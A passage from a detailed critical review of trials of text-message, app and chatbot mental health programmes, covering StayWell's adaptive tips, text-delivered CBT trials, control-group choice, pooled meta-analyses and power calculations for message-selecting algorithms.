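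In 2020, the fitted average mood rose from 6.24 to 6.58 over the first three weeks of the programme and then levelled off. In 2021, it rose from 6.28 to 6.61 in two weeks. Arévalo Avalos and colleagues credit the programme with this improvement, which is several times larger than the effect of any tip. But the trend has no comparison group, so it may be ordinary recovery. The average would also rise without anyone feeling better if unhappier people stopped answering, and participants answered only about 60 per cent of the mood questions.

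The three-hour measurement may also have missed some benefits. One building-mastery tip suggests taking longer breaks from devices over the next five days, which seems unlikely to change someone's mood by the same evening. The researchers did not know whether people were free to act on a tip when it arrived. The categories may also overlap, which would make any differences between them harder to detect. Arévalo Avalos and colleagues say some of their early messages did not fit neatly into one type.

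### Time of day and health

Figueroa and colleagues also conclude that sending messages in the afternoon is more effective. Mood ratings were 0.086 points higher when the message was due between 3 and 6 pm than when it was due in the morning. However, the mood question always came three hours after the message, so a later message also meant a later question. People may simply feel better in the evening than in the early afternoon. The researchers cite a large study in which mood was best in the morning, which counts against this explanation but does not rule it out. In their results section, they describe the difference as an effect of the time window on mood, not on how well the messages worked.

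The 2020 phase is ambiguous in the same way. Its late-afternoon difference was larger, at 0.18 points, but every participant got a tip every day, so there were no afternoons without a tip to compare against. In 2021 the difference was 0.02 points and not statistically significant.

The effects of some tips varied with people's health and the time of day. Building-mastery and interpersonal-effectiveness tips raised mood when people in poor or fair health got them in the morning. Both kinds did less for people in good health (P = 0.005 and 0.011), who may already have the skills that the tips teach. Accumulating-positives and PLEASE tips did less in the late afternoon than in the morning (P = 0.040 and 0.034), perhaps because a suggestion to exercise or plan something pleasant is more useful earlier in the day.

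But the analysis included at least 30 tests. These examined whether each of the six effects varied with health, difficulty meeting basic needs, day in the study and time window, which counts as two comparisons (early afternoon and late afternoon, each against morning). At the usual 5 per cent threshold, one or two of 30 tests would be expected to be significant by chance. Four were, which is more than expected but not many more. None of the four has a P value below about 0.0017, the threshold under a strict correction for 30 tests. Figueroa and colleagues report no such correction.

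The health result is also based on few people, since only 93 of the 373 participants rated their health as less than good. With seven options and three time windows, the software would have sent this group about 270 morning tips of each category, and not all of those led to a rating.

The researchers repeated the analysis with people who had at least 50 days of data, using only ratings given within three to five hours of the tip. The pattern held and in places became stronger. For example, the difference by health for interpersonal-effectiveness tips had a P value of 0.001. This makes it less likely that late replies or early dropouts explain the pattern, but it is not a replication, because most of the data are the same. Restricting the analysis to people who kept replying could also bias the results if the tips affected who stayed.

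Figueroa and colleagues suggest that building-mastery and interpersonal-effectiveness tips may not be appropriate for people in good health. Making this a fixed rule would withhold two of the six skills from three-quarters of the participants on weak evidence. It would be better to use the result as a starting assumption for a learning algorithm, which could send these tips slightly more often to people in poor health and adjust if their ratings did not support this. A new trial could also state this one prediction in advance and test it without the other 29.

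### Stronger exercises and better timing

A twenty-word tip sent at a random hour is a very weak treatment, so other researchers have tried fuller exercises and better-timed prompts. In the ALERT trial, 72 people at increased risk of mental disorders, with an average age of 23, answered four short surveys a day for 16 days. The software picked two of the four surveys at random, and participants did a brief exercise after each of those two. Thirty minutes after every survey, they rated their feelings again.

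*Addressing mental health with daily-life ecological momentary interventions (ALERT)* (2026) reports that exercises in gratitude and in savouring pleasant experiences increased positive feelings and reduced negative ones. Exercises in accepting one's feelings also increased positive feelings, and reduced negative ones when these were high. Cognitive reappraisal, or looking for another way to interpret a situation, did neither.

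This is the best evidence so far that one brief prompt can change how someone feels, at least for half an hour. It doesn't contradict StayWell, which only sent a text and measured mood much later. Participants also knew when they had done an exercise, and someone who has just listed things she is grateful for may feel she ought to report being happier. The ranking of techniques may also not hold elsewhere. Reappraisal is closest to StayWell's helpful-thinking tips, which had one of that study's two highest estimates, though the differences between its categories could easily be due to chance.

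Elmer, Wolf and colleagues (2025), in *A Social Support Just-in-Time Adaptive Intervention for Individuals With Depressive Symptoms*, tested when to send a prompt. Their 25 participants were looking for a psychotherapist and completed 2,689 surveys over three weeks. The app asked about negative emotions, stress, loneliness and brooding, and whether it would help to talk to someone. At each survey the software picked one of four rules at random:

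- send a prompt if any kind of distress reached 5 on a 7-point scale;
- send one if distress was unusually high for that person;
- send one if the person had said that talking would help;
- send nothing.

The app sent 377 prompts encouraging people to contact someone they knew. Distress fell 0.06 to 0.14 standard deviations more after a prompt than at similar moments without one, depending on the measure, but none of these differences was statistically significant. For comparison, the largest effect in StayWell was about 0.03 standard deviations. People also reported seeking more support after a prompt (3.20 compared with 2.72 on a 7-point scale, P = 0.04). That P value is probably too low, because the test treated repeated answers from the same person as if they came from different people.

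The clearest difference was between the rules for triggering prompts. People acted on 43 per cent of the prompts they got after saying that talking would help, compared with 22 or 23 per cent of those triggered by distress scores. They also rated the timing as better. People who have just said that talking would help are more likely to talk anyway, and only 46 prompts were of this kind. Still, one direct question worked better here than a statistical estimate of each person's usual distress, and it is much simpler to build. Two of the 25 participants gave fairly high ratings to statements that the surveys or asking others for help had made their mental health worse.

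Horwitz, Anand and colleagues (2026) randomised texting by the week in *Low-burden preventative digital mental health interventions for first-year college students*. Their pilot had 120 students with mild to moderate depressive symptoms, 90 of whom could receive supportive texts. Each week the software gave these 90 a two-in-three chance of being assigned texts, and in weeks with texts it sent a message on about half the days.

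Depression scores, on a scale from 0 to 27, were 0.21 points higher at the end of texting weeks than at the end of other weeks (95 per cent interval −0.28 to 0.71). Anxiety scores were 0.22 points higher (−0.28 to 0.73). Higher scores are worse, so there was no sign of a benefit, but the differences are small enough to be chance and the pilot was not designed to detect clinical effects. Students were also slightly less willing to look for help online in texting weeks. This was the only significant result among 14 comparisons, and the analysis did not correct for multiple tests, so the result needs confirmation before anyone treats it as a harm. Only 46 per cent of students found the texts useful, while 77 per cent said weekly graphs of their own scores gave them valuable insight.

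### How much data an algorithm would need

StayWell's best and worst categories differed by about 0.05 points. The standard formula for comparing two averages shows how many ratings it would take to detect a difference that small. For 80 per cent power (an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference) at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the number of independent ratings per category is:

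n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² ÷ difference²

With an SD of 1.92 and a difference of 0.05, *n* is about 23,000 replies per category. One person gets each category eight or nine times in 60 days, so the comparison would need about 2,700 people who replied to every message. An algorithm that learned from only one person would need about 440 years at the same message rate.

This calculation is too pessimistic in some ways. The SD of 1.92 includes lasting differences between people, which are irrelevant to whether a tip helps a given person. If those differences make up half the variance, adjusting for each person's usual mood cuts the requirement to about 11,600 ratings per category. Figueroa and colleagues seem to have got little of this gain, since their standard errors are about what the full SD would produce if people answered three-quarters of the mood questions.

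An average can also hide large individual differences. If a kind of tip raises mood by half a point in some people and lowers it by nearly as much in others, the average effect is close to zero, but there is still a lot to gain from personalisation. These effects would be hard to detect from one person's data, however. With eight ratings per category and a day-to-day SD of 1.36 (assuming half the variance is between people), a difference would have to be at least about 1.9 points to be detectable with 80 per cent power.

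An algorithm can work with less certainty than that, however, because it only has to choose better than chance. If one category is half a point better for someone, eight ratings of each would identify the better one about 77 per cent of the time. If the true difference is 0.05 points, they would do so only 53 per cent of the time. Learning from each person's ratings could therefore work if people differ a lot in what helps them. StayWell's average effects cannot show whether they do, and its subgroup results are only weak evidence that they do.

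Pooling everyone's ratings eases the shortage, but mainly for effects that many people share, including those linked to information the software has, such as health or time of day. Even these effects take a lot of data to detect. A trial of StayWell's size has 80 per cent power to detect a difference in a tip's effect between people in good health and everyone else only if that difference is at least about 0.36 points. When a trial is too small to detect an effect reliably, the results that do reach significance tend to be overestimates, which is another reason for caution about the health findings.

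A large public service could collect enough data quickly. If Text4Hope's 54,000 subscribers were all enrolled at once and 60 per cent of them replied, it would have 23,000 ratings for each of seven options in about five days. But if the average difference between categories is 0.05, switching everyone from the worst category to the best would raise mood by only 0.05 points on a nine-point scale.

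## Whether texting and other digital programmes reduce symptoms

A programme could work even if a single tip in it barely changes anyone's mood by the evening. Researchers test the whole programme by comparing people who get it with people who get something else. The size of the difference depends a great deal on what the comparison group gets.

### Therapy by text

Some of the largest effects come from two trials of CBT for young adults. Mason (2023), in *Testing Mechanisms of Change for Text Message–Delivered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy*, turned an established therapy manual into 474 automated texts, sent every other day for 64 days. The programme is closer to a written exercise than to a daily tip. A participant gets about 15 texts each treatment day, many of them only after she answers the previous one. In one conversation, she rates her mood, reads a list of ten negative thinking patterns,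 picks one she has used recently and describes what set it off. If she answers "unsure", the software sends her the list again. The designers wrote every branch in advance.

Mason recruited 103 Americans aged 18 to 25 through Facebook and Instagram. All had at least moderate symptoms of depression, and none had received treatment for it in the previous three months. Fifty got the texts and 53 went on a waitlist. After three months, depression scores had fallen about nine points more in the texting group, on a scale from 0 to 63 (95 per cent interval 5 to 13). The standardised mean difference was 0.76, so the average person in the texting group was doing better than about 78 per cent of the waitlist group.

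In the texting group, 25 of the 47 people who answered the final questionnaire (53 per cent) had minimal symptoms or none, compared with 8 of the 53 on the waitlist. Dropout cannot explain the result, because the texting group's share would still be 50 per cent if the three people with missing scores had all stayed depressed.

Most of the advantage appeared in the first month. Mason's team had earlier tested a four-week version of the programme on 102 young adults and found an effect of 0.63. The two trials provide little evidence that doubling the length helped, because with about 50 people per group, both this estimate and the longer version's 0.76 could easily be off by 0.4 in either direction.

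Mason, Coatsworth and colleagues (2025), in *Treating young adult generalized anxiety disorder with text-message delivered cognitive behavioral therapy*, used the same design for anxiety. They enrolled 102 young adults and found a difference of 0.83 on the GAD-7. A quarter of the texting group ended with minimal symptoms or none, compared with 5.5 per cent of the waitlist group. *Texting anxiety away*, the Mental Elf's commentary on the trial, reports that both groups started with average scores above 15, in the severe range. Within a month the texting group's average had fallen to the mild range, and the waitlist group's only to the moderate range. All but one participant completed the final assessment.

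These are good results for people who are getting no other treatment, but it is unclear how long the benefit lasts. The final questionnaires came about a month after the last text, and people on the waitlist could then start the programme, which ended the comparison. About 85 per cent of participants in both trials were women. Staff read every incoming text at least once a day, and in the depression trial a licensed professional also contacted anyone who reported suicidal thoughts or whose depression score had risen. A service without those staff might do less well.

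Mason also tried to establish how the texts worked. Increased activity accounted statistically for 57 per cent of the effect on depression, reduced brooding for 50 per cent, and fewer distorted thoughts for 41 per cent. These shares overlap, and together the three accounted for 63 per cent. However, only the texts were randomly assigned, and someone whose depression lifts for any reason will tend to do more and brood less. The combined analysis used changes in thinking and activity at two months to predict depression at three, which makes the evidence slightly stronger. But most of the improvement in depression had already happened by two months, so it could have caused those changes.

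### Reminders with two comparison groups

A waitlist trial cannot separate the effect of CBT techniques from the effect of getting regular messages. Santopetro, Jones and colleagues (2024) came closer by using three groups in *Examining a Fully Automated Mobile-Based Behavioral Activation Intervention in Depression*. They recruited 126 American adults with a PHQ-8 score of at least 10 and followed them for four weeks.

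One group got behavioural activation. Each person chose five enjoyable activities from a list, such as gardening or calling a friend, and got a text every morning reminding them to do at least two. The second group, the active control, got similar reminders to drink water, go to bed early, brush their teeth, wash and eat balanced meals. Both groups watched a short video that presented their activities as a way to combat depression, and reported each day on what they had done. The third group got no daily texts, only a weekly mood questionnaire.

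The table gives average depression scores on a scale from 0 to 42.

| Group | At the start | After four weeks | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoyable activities | 24.9 | 10.8 | 14.1 |
| Healthy habits | 25.3 | 13.7 | 11.6 |
| No daily texts | 27.6 | 17.9 | 9.7 |

After adjustment for starting scores, the enjoyable-activities group finished 7.27 points lower than the group without texts (95 per cent interval 1.36 to 13.18). It finished 3.55 points lower than the healthy-habits group, a difference that was not statistically significant (95 per cent interval 10.33 points lower to 3.22 points higher). For anxiety, both kinds of reminder did better than no texts and did not differ significantly from each other.

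These figures may be unreliable for two reasons. Only 23 of the 41 people in the healthy-habits group supplied final depression scores, compared with 31 of 39 in the enjoyable-activities group and 43 of 46 in the group without texts. If the people who gave no final score were those the reminders did not help, the healthy-habits group looks better than it should. The researchers also registered the trial only afterwards, so there was no advance public record of which outcomes they planned to compare.

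People who start a month more depressed than others usually end it more depressed too, but in Santopetro and colleagues' study the starting scores did not predict the final ones on any of the four measures. The researchers recruited on Facebook, offered up to $50, and acknowledge that they could not establish the quality of their participants. Some people may have exaggerated their symptoms to qualify and then answered carelessly, which would make scores fall steeply in every group, including the one without texts. Dishonest enrolment is a known risk of recruiting this way. Mason removed 17 enrolments as possible frauds after a burst of sign-ups with similar names.

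The group without texts started about three points higher, and the adjustment hardly corrected for this because the two sets of scores were only weakly linked. This affects the main result. When the falls in scores are compared instead of the final scores, the advantage of enjoyable activities over no texts shrinks from 7.3 points to 4.4.

### Why waitlist comparisons give larger effects

Despite these problems, the trial shows how the choice of control group can change a result. Of the 7.27-point gap between enjoyable activities and no texts, healthy-habit reminders account for 3.72 points and the switch to enjoyable activities for the other 3.55. In standard deviations, the enjoyable-activities programme has an effect of about 0.73 against no texts, close to Mason's 0.76, and about 0.34 against the reminders. The exact split is very uncertain because the intervals around both parts include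 zero.

Natural recovery affects all the groups, so it does not explain the difference between them. Unlike people on a waitlist, those who get texts also have someone apparently taking an interest in them, a daily prompt to reflect, and a reason to expect improvement. Waiting may even hold people back if they put off looking for other help because they know the programme is coming.

An active control can also make a programme look less effective than it is. Sleep and regular meals may well improve mood, so the healthy-habits reminders could themselves be a treatment. People who received them completed more activities a day than the enjoyable-activities group (3.5 compared with 2.9) and enjoyed them about as much. A small difference between the groups may mean that both programmes work.

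The more useful comparison depends on the decision. If a health service has nothing else to offer people in a long queue, it can reasonably use a waitlist trial to find out whether texts are better than nothing. A designer who wants to know whether the CBT content is worth including needs an active control. Testing whether an algorithm should choose the content also requires an active control, which is why StayWell and DIAMANTE compared adaptive messages with random ones.

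Trials with active controls need many more participants because the differences they are trying to detect are smaller. Detecting a standardised difference of 0.73 with 80 per cent power takes about 30 people per group, but detecting 0.34 takes about 136. Santopetro and colleagues planned their trial around an expected effect of 0.83 against no treatment, so it had little chance of detecting a modest difference between the two kinds of reminder.

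### Supportive texts for psychiatric patients

Text4Support uses much simpler messages than Mason's programme, and its patients are often more seriously ill. Mao, Shalaby and colleagues (2025), in *Supportive Text Messaging and Peer Support for Patients*, followed 1,098 people after they left psychiatric hospitals in Alberta. One group got only usual care, a second also got the daily texts for six months, and a third got the texts and regular sessions with a trained peer supporter who had recovered from mental illness. Clinical staff picked people at higher risk of readmission for the third group, so it is not comparable with the other two.

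No group did significantly better than another on depression or anxiety at any point. Well-being was higher with texts alone at six weeks, but not later. Mao and colleagues report significant overall differences between the groups at six months, with P values of 0.01 for anxiety and 0.03 for depression. However, the test statistics they print correspond to P values of about 0.07 and 0.09, which fits better with their finding no significant difference between any two groups.

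The lack of a clear effect is weak evidence against the texts, because only 20 per cent of patients answered the questionnaires at six weeks and 15 per cent at six months. Those who answered may have been unusually well or unusually keen on the programme.

Hospital records avoid this problem. *Effectiveness of Text Messages and Text Messages Plus Peer Support* (Agyapong, Shalaby and colleagues, 2025) used them to analyse 1,070 patients from the same project, and only 28 people's records were missing. It compared each patient's hospital use in the six months before and after the original stay. With texts alone, the change in days spent in hospital was 7.28 days better than with usual care (95 per cent interval 1.08 to 13.48). The number of readmissions did not differ significantly with texts alone, but it fell further, by 0.26 per patient, in the group that got texts and could also get peer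 support.

A week less in hospital would be a large benefit from a very cheap service, but the trial's design makes the estimate less certain than its interval suggests. It was a stepped-wedge trial, in which groups of hospitals switch from usual care to the new service at different, randomly chosen times. Only four groups were randomised, but the analysis treated patients as if each had been randomised individually. It also did not adjust for the date. If hospitals were shortening stays anyway between 2022 and 2024, the analysis could wrongly attribute that change to the texts.

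Some services use texts to stay in touch with people after a suicide attempt or other self-harm. Agyapong and colleagues cite a trial by Stevens and colleagues in which brief text contact significantly reduced repeat hospital visits for self-harm. The evidence on suicidal thoughts is mixed. *Bridging the Psychological Treatment Gap Through Supportive Text Messaging*, a dissertation, reports a randomised trial of Text4Support in Nova Scotia in which suicidal thoughts fell more with texts than without. Mao and colleagues found no such difference in Alberta at six weeks or three months, though many people did not answer, and those in crisis may have been among them. Fewer hospital visits would not necessarily mean fewer suicidal thoughts, since a text can also change where someone turns for help. Mason's depression results do not apply to this group, because the trial excluded people who reported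 suicidal thoughts at screening.

### Pooled results for texting

Two reviews have combined trials of texting for depression, and both found small average benefits that could be due to chance. *Effectiveness of text messaging interventions for the management of depression* (Senanayake and colleagues, 2019) is the source of the estimate of 0.23 given earlier (−0.02 to 0.48), and it called the evidence marginal. *Text messages to reduce depressive symptoms* (Cox and colleagues, 2020) pooled seven trials with 1,918 participants. According to Suffoletto, depression was 0.27 standard deviations lower with texts, with an interval from 0.54 lower to 0.01 higher.

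Neither result proves that texting does not work, since both intervals include effects of half a standard deviation and only just reach zero. The averages also combine very different programmes. Of the nine trials in Senanayake and colleagues' review, only five tested texting by itself, and the others combined it with treatments such as CBT. In Cox and colleagues' review, the effect was larger when the messages dealt with mood, used CBT and arrived at least twice a week. Such comparisons between trials are only suggestive, because the trials also differed in their participants and control groups.

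Individual trials of supportive texts have found much larger effects. *The Text4HealthyAging Program* describes one in which people with major depression got two texts a day. After three months, their depression scores had improved by 7.9 points more than those of people who got usual treatment, an effect size of 0.85. The confidence interval ran from 2.8 to 13.1 points, so the true effect could be much smaller.

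Both reviews are older than the trials by Mason and by Santopetro and colleagues, and Suffoletto's 2024 overview still relied on those reviews for depression. Adding the newer trials would probably raise the average effect, but mainly because of their comparisons with waitlists and untreated groups.

### Apps, just-in-time programmes and chatbots

Larger reviews cover programmes that run on apps. The most relevant to adaptive texting is *Effectiveness of just-in-time adaptive interventions* (von Lützow, Neuendorf and Scherr, 2025), which combines trials of just-in-time programmes with trials of simpler "momentary" ones that deliver exercises during daily life. Across 22 trials with 2,045 people, the average effect was 0.15 (0.05 to 0.26). This means the average user would do better than about 56 per cent of the comparison group.

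The effect size for benefit was 0.21 (0.10 to 0.31) for symptoms of depression and anxiety and 0.03 for positive well-being, but these two results do not differ significantly. A trial would need about 700 people per group to reliably detect an effect of 0.15, while the trials in this review averaged 93 people in total.

Von Lützow and colleagues emphasise that the benefit was significant only in trials that used an alternative intervention as the control (0.16, 0.03 to 0.29), and not in those that used waitlists, usual care or no treatment. If waitlists inflate effects, one would expect the opposite. But more trials used an alternative intervention than any other control, so that estimate was more precise. A direct test found no sign that the effect depended on the type of control (P = 0.80), though it included only four waitlist trials and could have missed a real difference.

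The review's claim that benefits last up to six months has a more serious problem, because it rests on a figure that leaves out the control groups. That figure, an average effect of 0.65 at follow-up, compares people who used the programmes with their own scores at the start. It is more than four times the effect at the end of the programmes. In Santopetro and colleagues' trial, people who got no daily texts improved by about one standard deviation in four weeks. Even if careless answers exaggerated that change, an improvement of 0.65 over several months could easily happen without any programme.

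For apps in general, the 2024 meta-analysis of 176 trials found average effects of 0.28 for depression and 0.26 for anxiety. Goldberg, Lam and colleagues reviewed 14 earlier meta-analyses of phone-based programmes. Smartphone programmes had effects of 0.32 to 0.47 when compared with inactive controls, such as waitlists. None of the results met the reviewers' strictest standard for convincing evidence.

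The review *Mobile apps to reduce depressive symptoms and alcohol use in youth* found that mindfulness apps reduced depression by 0.36 standard deviations when the control group got nothing, and by 0.27 when it got something else. For anxiety, the effects were 0.35 and 0.24, and the second was not statistically significant. This pattern fits the idea that waitlists inflate effects, but the comparison rests on three trials with one kind of control group and two with the other, and the reviewers rated the certainty of the evidence as very low.

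The next table gives the pooled results for depression and related symptoms in PHQ-8 points, converted using the standard deviation of 5.93 among StayWell's participants at the start. The conversion is approximate because the trials used different scales and studied different populations.

| Programmes | Control group | Standardised difference | Approximate PHQ-8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texting (Senanayake and colleagues) | Mixed | 0.23 | 1.4 |
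| Texting (Cox and colleagues) | Mixed | 0.27 | 1.6 |
| Just-in-time and momentary, symptoms only (von Lützow and colleagues) | Mixed | 0.21 | 1.2 |
| Smartphone programmes (Goldberg and colleagues) | Inactive | 0.32 to 0.47 | 1.9 to 2.8 |
| Mindfulness apps for young people | Nothing | 0.36 | 2.1 |
| Mindfulness apps for young people | Active | 0.27 | 1.6 |

One or two points is a small change for someone who starts with a score of 11. It might still be worthwhile for a service that costs very little per person and reaches many thousands, provided that the benefit is real and the people who use the service would otherwise get nothing.

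There are now more trials of chatbots than of texting. In *Systematic review and meta analysis of chatbots*, Sohn, Ha and colleagues found 38 trials with depression results from 7,401 people, and 34 with anxiety results from 7,621. In the 2025 trial of Therabot, a chatbot that uses a language model to write its replies, 210 adults got either four weeks of access or a place on a waitlist. The effect on depression was between 0.8 and 0.9, about as large as in Mason's trials. But ChatGPT also did well in the three-week trial described earlier, so a large effect against a waitlist does not show that a chatbot's therapeutic design caused it. Chatbot results also don't apply directly to texting programmes, because a person can tell a chatbot about a specific problem and get an answer to it.

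### The quality of the trials

Pooling trials reduces the influence of chance but does not remove faults the trials share. Von Lützow and colleagues rated only one of their 23 studies as at low risk of bias, mostly because participants did not use the programmes as intended or did not supply final scores. In the review of apps for young people, 26 of 36 trials had a high risk of bias and two had a low risk.

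In *Methodological quality in randomised clinical trials of mental health apps*, Linardon, Xie and colleagues (2025) scored the 176 app trials, from 2011 to 2023, on 20 indicators of quality and design to see whether standards are rising. Only three indicators changed significantly over time. More trials registered their plans in advance, more reported adverse events, and fewer tested an app reported to run on ordinary iPhones or Android phones.

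The odds that a trial was registered rose by 27 per cent a year. At that rate, a field with 20 per cent of its trials registered would reach about 45 per cent in five years. Without registration, researchers who measure several outcomes can emphasise whichever one turned out best.

The other indicators may have changed more than they appear to. When Linardon and colleagues left out three unusually good early trials, they also found improvement in how trials handled missing data and in their use of intention-to-treat analysis. Progress on these would make the newer trials more trustworthy. Slow improvement in other indicators would be hard to detect with 176 trials spread over 12 years.

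Replication is still rare, at fewer than one in five app trials. Mason's work on texting is a partial exception, since three trials of similar programmes have produced effect sizes of 0.63, 0.76 and 0.83. But the same group ran all three trials and compared each programme with a waitlist. An independent team could learn more by sending the control group an equally long series of interactive texts without the CBT exercises.

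## Whether choosing messages by algorithm adds benefit

Most of the trials in the last section compared texts with no texts or with another kind of contact. To measure what an algorithm adds, researchers have to give two groups messages from the same library, at about the same rate, and let the algorithm choose for only one of them. Few trials have done this. Two examples are StayWell, a large trial that measured symptoms, and DIAMANTE, which measured walking.

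### StayWell's three groups

StayWell's software randomly assigned people, in equal proportions, to three groups. The adaptive group received tips chosen by the algorithm, the random group received randomly drawn tips, and the control group received only the daily mood question. Arévalo Avalos and colleagues predicted that symptoms would fall most in the adaptive group and least in the control group. The table gives average scores for the 949 people who completed the final questionnaire.

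| Group | People | PHQ-8 at start | PHQ-8 at end | Change | GAD-7 at start | GAD-7 at end | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 313 | 11.52 | 8.38 | −3.14 | 10.56 | 7.62 | −2.94 |
| Random | 322 | 10.89 | 8.39 | −2.50 | 9.81 | 7.71 | −2.10 |
| Mood question only | 314 | 10.91 | 8.25 | −2.66 | 9.95 | 7.77 | −2.18 |

The adaptive group improved most on both scales, but the differences among the three groups were not statistically significant (P = 0.234 for depression and 0.053 for anxiety). Contrary to the prediction, people who got random tips improved slightly less than people who got no tips.

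The paper gives no confidence interval for the difference between the adaptive and random groups, but its figures are enough to calculate one. The difference in PHQ-8 change is 3.14 − 2.50 = 0.64 points. Individual changes had a standard deviation of 4.73 in the adaptive group and 4.93 in the random group, so the standard error of the difference is:

√(4.73²/313 + 4.93²/322) = 0.38

This gives a 95 per cent interval from about −0.1 to 1.4 points. The standardised difference is about 0.13. The trial doesn't prove that the algorithm was useless, because the data do not quite exclude an extra benefit of 1.4 points, which would be as large as the average benefit that reviewers have found for texting as a whole.

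StayWell was too small to settle the matter. For 80 per cent power, the formula used earlier for mood ratings gives the number of people needed in each group:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 4.83² ÷ 0.64² ≈ 900

The trial had about a third of that, which gave it roughly a 39 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of 0.64 points. It could reliably detect only differences of about 1.1 points or more. The original plan by Figueroa and colleagues was far more optimistic, assuming a standardised difference of 0.5 between algorithmic and random selection, which a trial of 128 people in total could detect. That is twice the effect of about 0.25 that pooled trials have found for texting itself, so the plan in effect assumed that better selection would add twice the benefit of the texts.

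The final scores favour the algorithm less than the changes from baseline do. On the PHQ-8, the adaptive and random groups ended 0.01 points apart. The adaptive group improved more only because it started 0.63 points higher, a gap that chance could easily produce. High scores tend to fall further whatever messages people receive, so this group would probably have improved more even with random tips.

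The standard way to correct for a difference in starting scores is to adjust for them. The published standard deviations imply that each extra point at the start was associated with about 0.59 extra points at the end. If the algorithm had no effect, the adaptive group should therefore have finished 0.37 points above the random group, but it finished 0.01 points below. This gives an adjusted advantage of about 0.4 points, with an interval from roughly −0.3 to 1.0. A trial would need about 1,900 people per group to detect a benefit that small.

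The algorithm's best result was for anxiety. GAD-7 scores fell 0.84 points more in the adaptive group than in the random group (interval 0.1 to 1.6), a difference that could have counted as significant if the trial had planned only this comparison. But StayWell had three groups and two main outcomes, which made a chance finding more likely. The adaptive group also started 0.75 points higher on this scale, and the same adjustment reduces its advantage to about 0.55 points (−0.1 to 1.2).

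More people in the adaptive group also found it very hard to pay for basic needs, at 32 per cent compared with 23 per cent in the random group. Excluding 97 people after a coding error in the adaptive group may have made the groups less alike too. But similar shares supplied final scores, 83 per cent of the adaptive group and 85 per cent of the random group, so uneven dropout at the final questionnaire is unlikely to have hidden a large benefit.

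### People with milder symptoms

After finding no overall difference, Arévalo Avalos and colleagues divided the participants by their starting scores. Among the 403 people who began below 10 on the PHQ-8, the adaptive group improved by 1.18 points more than the random group (95 per cent interval 0.10 to 2.26, P = 0.028). In the paper's summary, they report that people with minimal to mild depression benefited from the algorithm.

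That conclusion is premature. The researchers ran the comparison in four subgroups, above and below the cut-off on each of the two scales, and chose this split after seeing the main results. Only one subgroup showed a significant difference (P = 0.021 across the three groups), and a strict correction for four tests would require a P value below 0.0125.

A significant result in one subgroup and none in another does not establish that the algorithm works better in the first. That requires a direct comparison of the two effects, which the paper does not report, but the published figures allow a rough one. If the advantage was 0.64 points overall and 1.18 points below the cut-off, then the advantage above the cut-off must have been about 0.2 points. The two effects then differ by about 0.9 points, with a standard error of about 0.7, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

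The gap may be partly due to the random group doing badly. People below the cut-off improved by only 0.47 points on average across all three groups, so given the 1.18-point difference, the random group's scores probably hardly changed. According to the discussion section, the adaptive group did better than both other groups, but the follow-up test in the results compares it only with the random group. The missing comparison with the control group would be more useful to a service deciding whether to send tips at all.

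The possible benefit for people with mild symptoms is still worth testing. The researchers suggest that the skills may be newer to these people, or that they find it easier to act on a suggestion. If the true difference is 1.18 points, a new trial would need only about 140 people with mild symptoms per group, because their scores vary less. But effects found by searching through subgroups usually shrink when studies are repeated, and detecting a difference half as large would take about 560 people per group.

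### Why all three groups improved about equally

One explanation is that the daily mood question is itself a treatment. CBT therapists commonly ask patients to track their moods, and someone who rates hers every day may notice what makes it worse. StayWell could have provided some evidence on this, because its software gave some people feedback more often than others. If monitoring relieves symptoms, more feedback might relieve them further. But the researchers report only how the feedback affected replies.

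Natural recovery would explain the same result without any treatment effect. About a quarter of the participants came from a clinical-trials website that matched them to studies partly by their symptoms, which makes high starting scores more likely. PHQ-8 depression scores fell by 4.45 points among people who started at 10 or above, and by 0.47 among the rest. Recovery from a bad spell would produce this pattern, but so could an effective treatment, because higher scores have further to fall. An untreated group would be needed to tell the two explanations apart.

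Both explanations account for the improvement in the control group. They do not directly explain why the algorithm did no better than chance, but they suggest that the tips it chose from had little effect. Compared with no tips, random tips worsened PHQ-8 scores by 0.16 points, with an interval from 0.9 points worse to 0.6 points better. The average benefit of the tips was therefore small at best, in line with the tiny effects of single messages.

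The other possibility is that the algorithm hardly personalised anything. As described earlier, its mix of categories looked much like a random draw. Someone who gets one of seven options at random each day for 58 days will receive each option 8.3 times on average, with a standard deviation of 2.7. Among about 375 such people, the most times anyone receives a given option will usually be between 15 and 18. In the adaptive group, this maximum also ranged from 15 to 18 across the seven options.

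The message categories differed so little in their average effects that even a good algorithm might have chosen almost at random, so StayWell's result is weak evidence about what a learning algorithm could do with messages that differ more. It is better evidence about this product, because a service using the same software and message library should expect about the same result.

### Testing whether an algorithm personalised at all

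Message counts are a crude test, and they can also mislead in the other direction, by making a chance preference look well founded. A learning algorithm's forecast each day uses nearly the same data as the day before, so a lucky result in the first week can keep affecting its choices.

Ghosh, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Did we personalize?*, developed a test for this using a later HeartSteps trial, in which 91 people with mildly raised blood pressure got prompts to be more active. Five times a day, a form of Thompson sampling decided whether to send each person a suggestion. The algorithm learned separately for each user and kept the probability of sending between 20 and 80 per cent. The test works like this:

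1. Choose a measure of apparent personalisation. One measure was the share of days on which the algorithm predicted that a suggestion would increase a person's steps. A share of at least 90 per cent or at most 10 per cent counted as a firm preference.
2. Build an artificial copy of each user for whom suggestions have no effect. The copy keeps the person's real circumstances and unexplained ups and downs in step counts, but the effect of a suggestion is set to zero.
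3. Run the same algorithm on each copy 500 times, with new random draws each time.
4. Compare the real result with the 500 simulated ones.

In the real trial, the algorithm's choices showed a firm preference with 18 of the 63 users who had enough reliable data. This is weak evidence of success, because about 20 per cent of the simulated trials produced a higher number even though no suggestion had any effect in them.

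The results for individual users were more encouraging. The algorithm's estimates indicated that suggestions helped 17 of the 18 users, a count that none of the 500 simulated trials reached. When Ghosh and colleagues tested each of the 18 users separately, the result held up for 13 but could easily have been due to chance for the other five.

The researchers also tested whether the algorithm had learned to respond to circumstances. For 39 of 60 users, more than in any simulation, its forecasts depended consistently on whether the person's recent activity at that time of day had been more variable than usual. Its forecasts depended consistently on app use for 4 of 43 users, fewer than occurred by chance in the simulations. The trial's designers had expected app use to be informative, so this result gave them a reason to redefine the measure or leave it out of the next version.

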